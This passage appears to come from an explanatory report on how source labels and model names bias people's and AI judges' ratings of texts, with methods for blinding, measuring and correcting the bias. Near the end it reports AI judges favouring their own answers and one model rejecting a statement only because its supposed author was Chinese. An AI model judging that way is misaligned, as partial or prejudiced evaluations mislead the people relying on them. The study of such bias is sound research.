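The reverse also happens, as people tend to think the things they like were made by humans. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which readers of a popular blog said whether a person or an AI had made each of 50 pictures, then named their favourite. Among the 9,152 people who had judged their own favourite, 76.6% thought it was human-made, compared with 54.6% of the other respondents who judged those pictures. After allowing for how often each person answered "human" and how human each picture looked to everyone, the difference was 22.1 percentage points. The difference was almost the same for AI-made and human-made favourites, so recognising famous paintings doesn't explain it.

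Chen and colleagues found a similar result for poems when they reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems, half by well-known poets and half by ChatGPT, and guessed the source of each. For each extra point they gave a poem on a 7-point quality scale, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call it human. They rated the AI's poems higher on average, so judging the source by quality often led them to the wrong answer.

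Several things could produce this link:

- Readers who think a person wrote a poem may enjoy it more, as the experiments with labels suggest.
- Readers who enjoy a poem may take their enjoyment as evidence that a person wrote it.
- Something else, such as a sense that every line is deliberate, may make a poem seem both better and more human.
- Readers who have just praised a poem may call it human to be consistent.

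Although the participants rated each poem before guessing who wrote it, the first explanation remains possible because they could have formed a belief before being asked about it. They had read on the consent page that the study was about perceptions of authorship, and the question came up after every poem, so from the second poem onward they knew to expect it. A reader could suspect an AI in the first line, enjoy the rest less, and give the poem a low rating before reporting the suspicion. Chen and colleagues cite a smaller study of images in which randomising the order of the two questions made no difference.

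Experiments with labels can't measure how much of this correlation comes from beliefs about the author. To test whether enjoyment affects those beliefs, an experimenter would have to change how much people enjoy a text without changing the text or what they know about it. Playing pleasant music to half the readers might work. If readers treat enjoyment as evidence of a human author, those who heard the music should attribute more texts to people. The effect should then shrink if the experimenter tells them that the music may have lifted their mood.

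In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), people rated unlabelled answers by therapists and language models, and whether they could tell the two apart didn't significantly predict their ratings. We can infer little from this about whether believing an answer was by an AI changed its rating, because someone who mistakes every therapist for a chatbot may still mark down every answer they believe is by an AI.

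### How Chatbot Arena hides the names

When two chatbots compete, raters already know that both answers come from AI, and only the models' names need hiding. Chatbot Arena, now called simply Arena, does this on a large scale. As Chiang and colleagues and Arena's *FAQ* describe it, a vote works like this:

1. A visitor types any question. The site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side, without names.
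2. If the visitor can't decide, they can continue the conversation with both models.
3. The visitor votes for one model, calls a tie or declares both bad.
4. The site reveals the two names.
5. For the next vote, the site draws a new anonymous pair, even if the visitor stays in the same chat.

Arena's ranking counts only votes cast before the models' names appear, a rule that Chiang and colleagues applied in the site's first week in 2023. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare. Arena keeps those votes for research but leaves them out of the ranking, so it doesn't have to correct them statistically. Companies can enter unreleased models under codenames.

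The rule guarantees that the site doesn't name the models before visitors vote, but visitors may still recognise them. Showing the names after each vote might make this easier, because a regular visitor sees hundreds of answers, each followed by the name of the model that wrote it, and can learn to tell the models apart. Arena could stop revealing the names, but finding out which model they preferred is part of what visitors get in return for voting.

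### How a response can reveal its model

The most obvious giveaway is a model naming itself, perhaps because the user asked who made it. Chiang and colleagues used a keyword filter to remove conversations that mention a model such as Claude or a company such as OpenAI. The filter will also remove a conversation that only asks about OpenAI's history, and it will miss any clue that doesn't contain a keyword.

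The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-4o revealed its identity in 13% of interactions and GPT-5.1 in 86%, and that the wording of the question mattered more than the choice of model. In a study with live conversations, raters might therefore learn the identity of only one of the two chatbots, which makes for a worse comparison than knowing both or neither.

A response can also reveal its model through its formatting and style, such as frequent headings and bullet points or certain opening phrases. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a program on about 10,000 responses from each of five chatbots. The program then identified which chatbot had written new responses 97.1% of the time, against 20% for random guessing.

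Removing the formatting did little to hide the source. When Sun and colleagues told four smaller models to answer in plain text, the program's accuracy at identifying them fell from 96.3% to 91.4%. Much of the evidence was in the choice of words, since the program did almost as well after the researchers shuffled the words into a random order. Accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model rephrased the responses.

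That program needed thousands of examples, but today's leading chatbots can do something similar with no special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five models who had written each text, without giving them a list of candidates. For texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the best three of the five named the right company at least 97% of the time.

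They were far worse at naming the exact model. Claude Fable 5.2, the best of the five, got it right for just one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026, usually naming an older model from the same company instead. So two recent versions from one company may be well hidden from each other even when the company is obvious. (Size matters less than one might expect. The program that Sun and colleagues trained could tell four sizes of the same model apart about 60% of the time.)

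A text's style can also suggest the wrong company. The best three models attributed almost every text by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. A rater who made the same mistake would judge Kimi's answer with Claude's reputation in mind, and a study that recorded only correct identifications would miss this.

Texts that an AI has only polished are harder to attribute to a particular model. In *Beyond Via* (2026), a program was 80% to 90% accurate at identifying which of two models had polished an abstract, but only about 60% accurate with four models.

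These results are all about programs, and there is little evidence on people. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles* reports that when the researchers behind the 97% program tried the task themselves with two models, they were right only 60% to 70% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Ordinary voters may well do worse than these specialists, although someone who talks to one chatbot every day might recognise it at once. No published study appears to have tested the people who vote on Arena.

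Readers may respond to differences between models without being able to name them. In the LinkedIn study, they suspected AI in 48.9% of the posts that Claude had altered and 37.2% of those that Gemma had altered.

However, raters may not have to rely on their own sense of style, because a paid rater working from home can paste a text into a chatbot and ask who wrote it. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon mislabeled only one of 9,687 human-written documents as AI prose and caught nearly all of the fully AI-written ones. A rater who checked would usually know whether AI wrote the text, even if the researcher had hidden the source.

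### Checking whether the blinding worked

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they compare a treatment with a dummy version, because patients may guess which one they got. A common check is to ask them and calculate *Bang's blinding index*:

index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all participants

People who say they are unsure count only in the denominator. The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, −1 if everyone guesses wrongly, and 0 if right and wrong guesses are equal in number.

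Suppose 100 people rate the AI's reply to the worried patient without a label. Afterwards, 50 say that an AI wrote it, 20 say a nurse did and 30 are unsure. The index is (50 − 20) / 100, or 0.30. This would happen if, for example, 30 people knew the answer, 40 guessed and split evenly between AI and nurse, and 30 declined to guess. The index can be read as the share of raters who identified the source, beyond those expected to do so by chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.45.

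Researchers disagree about whether 0.30 is acceptable. *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*, a trial of chiropractic treatment, counts anything up to 0.30 as successful blinding. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, a study of acupuncture trials, sets the limit at 0.2. The clinic would meet the first limit but not the second, so it should publish the figure and its interval instead of declaring whether blinding succeeded.

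The interval matters most in small studies. In *Enhancing the response inhibition skill of soccer players with repeated tDCS*, a trial of electrical brain stimulation, 5 of the 12 players who got the real treatment guessed correctly, 4 guessed wrongly and 3 were unsure. That gives an index of 0.08, which looks good, but the interval runs from −0.40 to 0.57, so the blinding could have been anything from excellent to very poor.

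A researcher should calculate the index separately for each source and consider the two figures together. In the LinkedIn study, the index was 0.00 for the altered posts and 0.45 for the human ones. Readers leaned toward answering "human", which raises the index for human posts and lowers it for altered posts by the same amount, so the higher figure doesn't mean they were especially good at recognising human writing. Averaging the two figures cancels out this bias and gives 0.23.

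This average also shows roughly how far guessing can distort a blind comparison. Earlier, we treated ratings without a label as a mixture of ratings by people who assume an AI and people who assume a human. If we split the unsure raters evenly between the two, and the label effect is the same for both texts, the mixture gives

blind rating of AI text − blind rating of human text = text effect + (average index × label effect)

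With an average index of 0.30 and a label effect of −0.22, as for the AI-written break-up advice, the second term is about −0.07, so the blind ratings would understate the AI's advantage by about 0.07 points. If the average index is zero, the term is zero even if every rater has a firm opinion about the author, because on average raters suspect both texts equally.

The formula assumes that raters already held their belief while rating and reacted to it as they would to a label. If some of them guessed "human" because they liked the text, part of the link between guesses and ratings comes from the raters' opinion of the text affecting their guesses, and the correction will be too large. The formula is better used to judge how serious the bias from guessing might be than to adjust the results.

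Removing everyone who guessed correctly, in order to keep only blind raters, creates a new error if liking a reply affects the guess. Suppose a nurse and an AI write equally good replies, and 100 people rate each one. Half of the raters give a 5 and half give a 3, so both replies average 4. Of the raters who gave a 5, 70% guess "human", compared with 50% of those who gave a 3. After the researcher removes the correct guessers, the AI's reply has 35 fives and 25 threes, an average of 4.17. The nurse's reply has 15 fives and 25 threes, an average of 3.75. The exclusions alone have given the AI a lead of 0.42 points.

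The index also needs a small change when raters choose among more than two sources. If they guess at random among five models, 20% will be right and 80% wrong, and the formula gives −0.60, as if somebody had misled them. Dividing the share of wrong guesses by the number of wrong options fixes this, since 0.20 − 0.80/4 = 0.

As with any question about authorship, raters should be asked to guess the source only after their last rating, so that the question doesn't set them thinking about AI. Asking after each text can affect every rating from the second text on. But by the end, people forget what they thought at the time and may base their guesses on the ratings they gave. Showing them each text again helps them remember.

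### A protocol for blind ratings

Let's say the clinic wants to compare its nurses' replies with those of two AI models, and has decided it needs blind ratings (the previous section covers when they are needed). The following steps hide the source about as well as is practical.

1. Remove names. Delete bylines, model names and remarks such as "as an AI". This means changing the texts that raters are supposed to judge. Throwing out whole replies avoids that, but if one model mentions itself more often, it will lose more replies than the others, and those that remain may not be typical of it.

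2. Make the formatting the same, but only if formatting isn't part of what raters are judging. If patients will receive plain text messages, converting everything to plain text costs nothing. If they will read the replies on a web page, a clear list may be a real advantage, and removing it means testing replies that no patient will ever see. It also leaves the wording untouched, and wording was enough for the program that Sun and colleagues trained.

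3. Randomise the position. When raters see two replies side by side, each source should appear on the left half the time, in random order. A habit of preferring the first reply then can't favour one source. This takes only a little extra record-keeping, but it doesn't hide anything.

4. Avoid mentioning AI until the ratings are finished, where ethics permits. People then agree to take part without knowing what the study is about, so the clinic will need an ethics committee's approval, and it shouldn't do this to real patients who may act on the advice. Raters who hear nothing about AI will also tend to assume a human author, as the LinkedIn readers did, so their ratings may resemble those under a human label. In a comparison between the two models alone, the clinic can say openly that both are AI and hide only the names.

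5. Record guesses at the end, with a "don't know" option. Ask for reasons too, as the researchers did in *Dual‐Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy*, a trial that used dummy lasers. "It named its maker" points to a leak, whereas "it was too kind for a busy nurse" shows the rater guessing from quality. The clinic should also ask whether anyone used a tool to check. All this takes time and tires people out. Loth and colleagues found that accuracy dropped after about 30 judgements in a row, so each person may have to rate fewer texts.

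6. If the label effect matters, add a group of raters who see randomly assigned labels. This is the expensive step. With 400 people for each of two labels, the group size suggested earlier for testing model names, pay would come to around £1,200 at the LinkedIn study's rate of £7 an hour for 13 minutes' work. Some of the labels will be false, which needs a stronger ethical justification than leaving them out. The clinic should ask these raters both what the label said and what they believed, because the answers can differ. *A Cracked Mirror* (2026) did this with 1,060 people who had chatted with an AI. It found that 89% remembered the researchers describing their partner as an AI, and 90% believed that it was one.

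7. Debrief everyone. Tell them who wrote each reply, correct any false labels, explain why the clinic withheld the source, and let them withdraw their data. Some will, which makes the sample smaller and perhaps less representative. People who often take part in online studies may also be more suspicious in the next one.

8. Report all of it. That includes the exact instructions, every change to the texts, the number of correct, wrong and unsure guesses for each source, and the results for all raters, including those who guessed correctly. This makes for a longer and less tidy report, and sometimes an embarrassing one. If the index turns out to be 0.30, the clinic can still say that it withheld the source, but it can't say that its raters didn't know it.

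## Preference data collected with model names visible

Suppose the clinic puts a thumbs-up button under every reply on its website, next to the words "Answered by GPT-5". It would soon have thousands of ratings from real patients at almost no cost, but each patient would be rating the model's name along with the reply.

Other products collect preference data in similar ways:

- **Side-by-side chats with chosen models.** A user picks two models by name, sends both the same question and votes, as in Arena's unranked comparisons.
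- **Thumbs up or down in a named product.** The user sees one response and knows which product, and often which version, wrote it.
- **Satisfaction surveys.** These usually ask about a model in general, so people answer from memory and may remember the model's reputation better than its responses.

### Who chose the model, and for what?

In all these cases the user normally picks both the model and the task, which can distort ratings even if names have no effect. Suppose a company offers a cheap model and a premium one, and both would get a thumbs-up on 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. Suppose also that 80% of the questions users send to the cheap model are easy, and 80% of those they send to the premium model are hard. The cheap model then gets a thumbs-up 84% of the time and the premium model 66%, an 18-point gap that comes entirely from the mix of questions.

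Different models also have different users. People who dislike a model's style stop using it, so approval among its remaining users can rise without any change in the model.

To measure the effect of the model's name alone, a company has to vary the name after the user has asked the question. It could replace the name with "an AI model" on a random share of responses, but users would assume they were still getting the model they had picked unless the company told them that it sometimes picks the model itself.

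Side-by-side chats reduce the problem because both models answer the same question. But the user still chooses the question, and someone who thinks a model is bad at arithmetic may ask it to do a sum to prove the point. Subtracting Arena's blind results from its named ones wouldn't isolate the effect of names, because the two sets of votes also come from different people, questions and pairs of models.

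### What public datasets record

Researchers who use preference data need to know whether voters saw the models' names. LMSYS (2023), the group that launched Chatbot Arena, released an early dataset of 33,000 conversations with votes, *chatbot_arena_conversations*. The dataset's description lists fields including both models' names, the conversation text and the vote, but none for whether the voter could see the names.

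Voters in this dataset probably didn't see the model names, since at the site's launch LMSYS analysed only votes cast while the names were hidden. But the site logged every interaction, so anyone using the dataset has to trust that it was filtered the same way.

A later release by the same site, LMArena (2025), contains 140,000 conversations and also has no such field among its main ones. It does record whether a vote was the first, second or later in its session. This matters because the site reveals the models' names after each vote, then gives the winning response to the next pair of models as context. About 30% of votes come after at least one reveal. Those voters know which model wrote the previous winning response, and they may recognise its style if that model or a closely related one appears again.

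Counting these later votes lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. LMArena found that two Gemini models did better when the previous winner was also a Gemini model, and suggests that they work better with context written by models from their own family. Voters who recognised a model's style could also have contributed to this result. Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping only the first vote from each session.

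*VisionArena*, a dataset of conversations about images, separates its material more clearly. One part contains 30,000 conversations in which users talked to two anonymous models and voted, and another contains 200,000 ordinary chats with a single model. It would be even better if every dataset had a column recording the exact label each voter saw.

### Adding reputation to the Bradley-Terry model

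When voters can see names, we can split a model's Bradley-Terry strength into q, the strength of its responses, and r, the strength of its reputation:

log-odds of choosing A over B = (qA − qB) + (rA − rB)

If raters see the true model names in every vote, A's q always appears together with A's r. Raising qA by 0.1 and lowering rA by 0.1 leaves every predicted result unchanged, so we can estimate only the sum q + r from these votes. More votes of the same kind would make that estimate more precise but would not separate q from r.

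Votes with hidden or swapped names make the split possible. The table uses the invented figures from the earlier example, in which GPT-5 won 53% of votes against GPT-4o when voters couldn't see the names and 60% when they could:

| What voters see | Log-odds of choosing A | Value in the example | A's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No names | qA − qB | 0.12 | 53% |
| True names | (qA − qB) + (rA − rB) | 0.41 | 60% |
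| Swapped names | (qA − qB) − (rA − rB) | −0.17 | 46% |

Subtracting the first row from the second gives a reputation gap of about 0.29. A researcher without blind votes can separate q from r by combining the true and swapped rows, as we did with Haverals and Martin's results.

The calculation assumes that a name has the same effect on every question and that voters don't recognise the models when the names are hidden. If 30% of the blind voters recognised both models and reacted as if they had seen the names, the blind result would already contain about 30% of the reputation gap. Subtracting the blind result from the named result would then recover only the other 70%.

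If the reputation term r differed by 0.28 between two models, equally good responses from them would split the vote about 57 to 43. The 0.28 is only illustrative, because it is the strength of the labels in the experiment with Queneau and GPT-4, which compared a human label with an AI label rather than two models' names. On the Elo scale, the gap would be about 49 points (0.28 × 400/ln(10)). The top two models on Chatbot Arena's first leaderboard were 87 points apart, so a reputation gap of this size could account for more than half of such a lead.

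### What a reward model learns from named votes

A reward model usually receives the question and the response but not the model name shown to raters. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that influences raters but doesn't reach the reward model *hidden context*. They prove that, with unlimited data on every pair, a reward model based on the Bradley-Terry formula ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a response beats the others. If a model's name wins a response extra votes, the response's Borda count rises, and the reward model scores it higher.

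How much harm this does depends on whether reputation is related to the text. If chance decided which responses carried a famous name, the names would add noise but generally leave the order of the responses intact. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this for hidden influences that are independent of one another and equally spread across responses. For example, a response that would win 60% of blind votes would win 59.8% if names added 0.28 to its log-odds half the time and subtracted 0.28 the other half. If names added or subtracted 2 instead, it would win only 54%, so the reward model would still prefer it but with much less confidence.

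In real data, famous names aren't spread at random, because they belong to particular models with their own styles. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes a similar argument about stressed raters. The paper has no data yet, but its reasoning applies equally to names. Independent effects centred on zero average out as the dataset grows, but a consistent bias in one direction doesn't. Checking whether raters agree won't reveal this bias either, because raters who all admire the same company will agree.

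Statisticians call the result *omitted-variable bias*, in which a model credits a cause it can't see to something it can. Suppose the log-odds of choosing a response depend on its style and its reputation:

log-odds = β × (difference in style) + (difference in reputation)

If an ordinary linear regression included only style, its estimate would be

estimated effect of style = β + Cov(difference in style, difference in reputation) / Var(difference in style)

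Cov is the covariance, which measures how far the two differences go together, and Var is the variance of the difference in style.

Now suppose a famous model writes 80% of its responses as bulleted lists and an obscure one writes 20% that way. Raters don't care about lists, so β is zero, but the famous name adds 0.28 more than the obscure one. We show the two responses in random order, so both differences average zero. In 64% of pairs only the famous model uses a list, in 4% only the obscure one does, and in the rest they match. Then

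Cov = 0.28 × (0.64 − 0.04) = 0.168

Var = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

estimated effect of a list = 0 + 0.168 / 0.68 ≈ 0.25

The reward model would learn that a list raises the log-odds of a response being preferred by 0.25. Between two otherwise equal responses, it would predict that raters prefer the one with a list 56% of the time. A chatbot trained on its scores would write more lists, even though no rater wanted them.

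The formula is only approximate because reward models are logistic, not linear. The error is tiny here. Lists win 56.1% of the pairs in which only one response has a list, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.25, the same value the formula gives. The error would be larger if the famous name were worth 2, since the formula would give 1.76 and the logistic model 1.63.

Real reward models can detect far more than lists. As we saw, a program can identify which chatbot wrote a response from its wording alone. Sun and colleagues found that, when choosing among five chatbots, such a program was right about half the time from just the first *token* (a word or piece of a word), compared with 20% for random guessing. A reward model could learn from the same clues to reward the famous model's overall writing style, and so recover nearly all of q + r without being given the model's name.

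Some evidence suggests that reward models amplify slight patterns in their training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the training data of four reward models. When only one response contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time, less than the 56% in our example. The researchers then rewrote responses to add jargon while changing as little else as possible. In more than half of the tests, the reward models' preferences between the two versions differed from those of most people. Across five features, including length and vagueness, having more of the feature had an average correlation of 0.36 with the reward model's preference and −0.12 with people's.

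These results don't prove that the slight skew in the data caused the models' strong preference. A strong preference also isn't always a mistake. Models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists too, and they and the reward models agreed more on lists than on any other feature.

### How reward models respond to corrupted labels

No one appears to have published results from training a reward model on votes influenced by model names. But researchers have deliberately corrupted preference data in other ways, mostly by recording the losing response as the winner in a random share of pairs.

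Reward models look fairly robust to wrong labels in these tests. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), their accuracy at predicting people's choices hardly changed until 30–40% of the labels were flipped. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones, which is milder because a random label is sometimes right. Accuracy on a standard test fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were replaced, and to 75.7% when half were.

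Accuracy can greatly understate the damage from wrong labels because it counts only whether the better response gets the higher score, not by how much. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on data with 0% to 50% of the labels flipped. With 10% flipped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But the better response's average lead over the worse one halved when about 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger.

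Wu also ran a practical test in which the reward models picked the best of up to 64 responses to a question. A reward model trained with half its labels flipped did no better than picking at random, yet the scores it gave its picks kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. Its scores increasingly followed length, so a reward model with nothing useful to learn from may rely on a superficial feature of the text.

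Which labels are wrong also matters. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners left the scores largely intact, but flipping them on the closest 30% nearly destroyed the scores. Model names also matter most in close pairs, though a reputation gap of 0.28 changes only about 7 votes in 100 there, far fewer than were flipped in this test. The result therefore suggests that names would do the most damage in close pairs, but it doesn't show how much.

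In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the chance that a label was flipped depended on features of the response, such as its length. A reputation tied to a model's style would produce errors more like these than like random ones. The study tested *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a chatbot on the preferences without a separate reward model. DPO's accuracy fell quickly as flips increased, while a method that estimated each label's chance of being wrong lost less accuracy. This seems to contradict the earlier tests, where training was robust to errors, but those tests used separate reward models and random errors, so we can't tell which difference matters.

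### Throwing named votes away, or correcting them

The simplest remedy is to discard every vote cast with names showing. This removes the named-model effect but leaves less data. It suits a site like Arena, which has plenty of blind votes, but it would leave the clinic with no preference data.

It could instead collect a small blind sample and use it to correct the large named one. Suppose it has 50,000 named votes between two models and gets people to judge another 500 pairs of replies twice, once with names and once, by different raters, without. A method called *prediction-powered inference* combines them:

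corrected share = blind share in small set + λ × (named share in large set − named share in small set)

Here λ is a weight, usually between 0 and 1, and is unrelated to the label strength in earlier sections. If model A wins 55% of the blind votes and 62% of the named votes in the small set, and 60% of the named votes in the large set, then with λ = 1 its corrected share is 55 + (60 − 62) = 53%. The term in brackets corrects for the small set happening to contain pairs that favour A.

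The named votes help only to the extent that they predict the blind ones. If individual votes are very noisy, a large λ makes the estimate worse, and the clinic would do better to set it near zero and rely on the blind votes. Named votes also can't replace blind ones. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that unless the less trusted labels predict the trusted ones perfectly, a correction that removes all the bias still leaves an error that depends on the size of the small trusted set, however many less trusted labels there are.

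They therefore accept a little bias in return for less random error. In the simplest case, the best weight on the corrected estimate is

weight = B² / (B² + V)

where B is the bias of the named votes and V is the variance of the corrected estimate. The rest of the weight goes to the named votes as they stand. If names add 7 percentage points and the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2 points (so V is 4), the weight is 49/53, or 92%. If names add only 1 point, it is 1/5, and the clinic should rely mainly on its named votes.

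Frankel and colleagues tested this method on labels produced by AI, not on votes cast with model names visible, and it did better than earlier methods when human labels were scarce. The clinic would also have to estimate B from the same small blind sample, and if that sample were very small, the clinic could end up trusting the wrong votes. With about 1,500 blind votes, it could estimate the strength gap between two evenly matched models to within 0.1, or 17 Elo points.

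### Adjusting for reputation or expectations

An easier option is to keep the named votes and add reputation to the statistical model as a *covariate*, an extra variable to adjust for. Arena already does this for style, by adding features of the responses to its Bradley-Terry model. But a language model's style varies between responses, while its true name stays the same. If all votes carry true names, a term for the name duplicates the term for the language model's strength, so q still can't be separated from r.

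A statistician could use a survey of how highly people think of each model to adjust the preference data for reputation, but the result might be wrong. Good models tend to earn good reputations, so removing everything associated with reputation would also remove some of the effect of real quality.

Morabito and colleagues recommend either hiding the model's identity or asking each user a few questions about their expectations alongside the rating. The questions would capture what that particular user thinks, and the clinic could ask them before the reply appears so that the reply can't affect the answers. But they have the same weakness as the survey. A patient may expect a lot from GPT-5 because its last ten replies were excellent, and adjusting for that expectation would penalise the model for those good replies. The questions could also make patients pay more attention to the model's name.

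Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to predict a range of scores for each response instead of one. A wide range suggests that something hidden is influencing raters. The method worked when they mixed votes on which response was more helpful with votes on which was less harmful. The share of variation that the text could explain fell to 53%, from 89% and 77% for the two kinds of vote separately. The method could probably also detect raters who disagree about a company. But if all the raters admire the same company and its models have a recognisable style, the votes will look consistent and the method may miss the influence.

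Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs of texts in which the version with more jargon, padding or another unwanted feature was always marked as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. This method requires knowing which features have gained undeserved credit, and adding too many pairs that mark lists as worse may produce a reward model that penalises useful lists.

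If the clinic only wants to compare two models, a better option is to assign one to each patient at random and put the same label, such as "Answered by our AI assistant", above both models' answers. Then r is the same for both and cancels out, and there is no self-selection because patients don't choose the model. The ratings also come from real patients with real questions. They can't show how either model would do under its own name, but that is an advantage for training a reward model.

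### Do AI judges avoid the problem?

Developers increasingly use a language model to choose the better response, because it is faster and cheaper than paying people. They can also easily leave the model names out of what the judge reads. But AI judges have their own biases, which hiding the names doesn't remove.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own nearly three positions higher.

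The researchers repeated the ranking for 200 of the questions, labelling every answer with its model's name. Self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15 (95% confidence interval for the change: −0.148 to −0.040). If the judges had favoured their own answers because of the name, showing it should have increased the effect. They seem instead to favour something in the text, perhaps a familiar style or way of reasoning.

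The experiment tests whether names change self-preference, but it can't detect a reputation that all the judges share. It measures self-preference by comparing a model's own ranking of its answer with the other models' rankings of that answer. If seeing the name "Claude" made all eight judges move Claude's answers up by one position, both sets of rankings would change equally and the measure would stay the same. The experiment therefore doesn't show that names hardly matter to AI judges.

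*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* tested how model names affect preferences, using 30 short blog posts by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The same three models chose the best post on each topic with no labels, with true labels and with two sets of false labels. Posts were generally more likely to be chosen when labelled "Claude" and less likely when labelled "Gemini", whichever model had written them. Claude chose its own posts 60% of the time when they were correctly labelled, but 18% of the time when they were labelled as Gemini's. Across the study, labels shifted votes by up to 50 percentage points and ratings of qualities such as coherence by up to 12.

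These are the largest shifts in an experiment with only ten topics, and the paper reports no confidence intervals, so the typical effect may be much smaller. The judges were also older models, such as ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Still, the experiment shows that a model's name can change AI judges' ratings, and that asking them to rate specific qualities may reduce the effect.

In Germani and Spitale's *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. There were ten conditions, including ones that gave no source, named an AI model as the source, or attributed the statement to a person from a particular country. When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rating model and writer.

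Naming an AI model usually changed the ratings by only a few points, and most judges agreed slightly less with statements attributed to an AI. The supposed author's nationality could matter much more. When a statement was attributed to "a person from China", DeepSeek's model agreed about 6 points less overall and 24 points less on international politics. It rated its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese author should not hold that view. Because the judges rated their agreement with political opinions rather than quality, these figures are weak evidence of how they would rate a medical reply or a short story.

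AI judges have a practical advantage because a language model can start afresh each time it rates a reply, whereas a person will remember having rated it under another name. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a summary of the same study, therefore suggests running each evaluation twice, with and without the source. The clinic could do this for thousands of replies and calculate the judge's r for each name, but it couldn't use that r to correct its patients' ratings. Haverals and Martin found that, on the same passages, labels shifted language models' judgments more than twice as much as people's.
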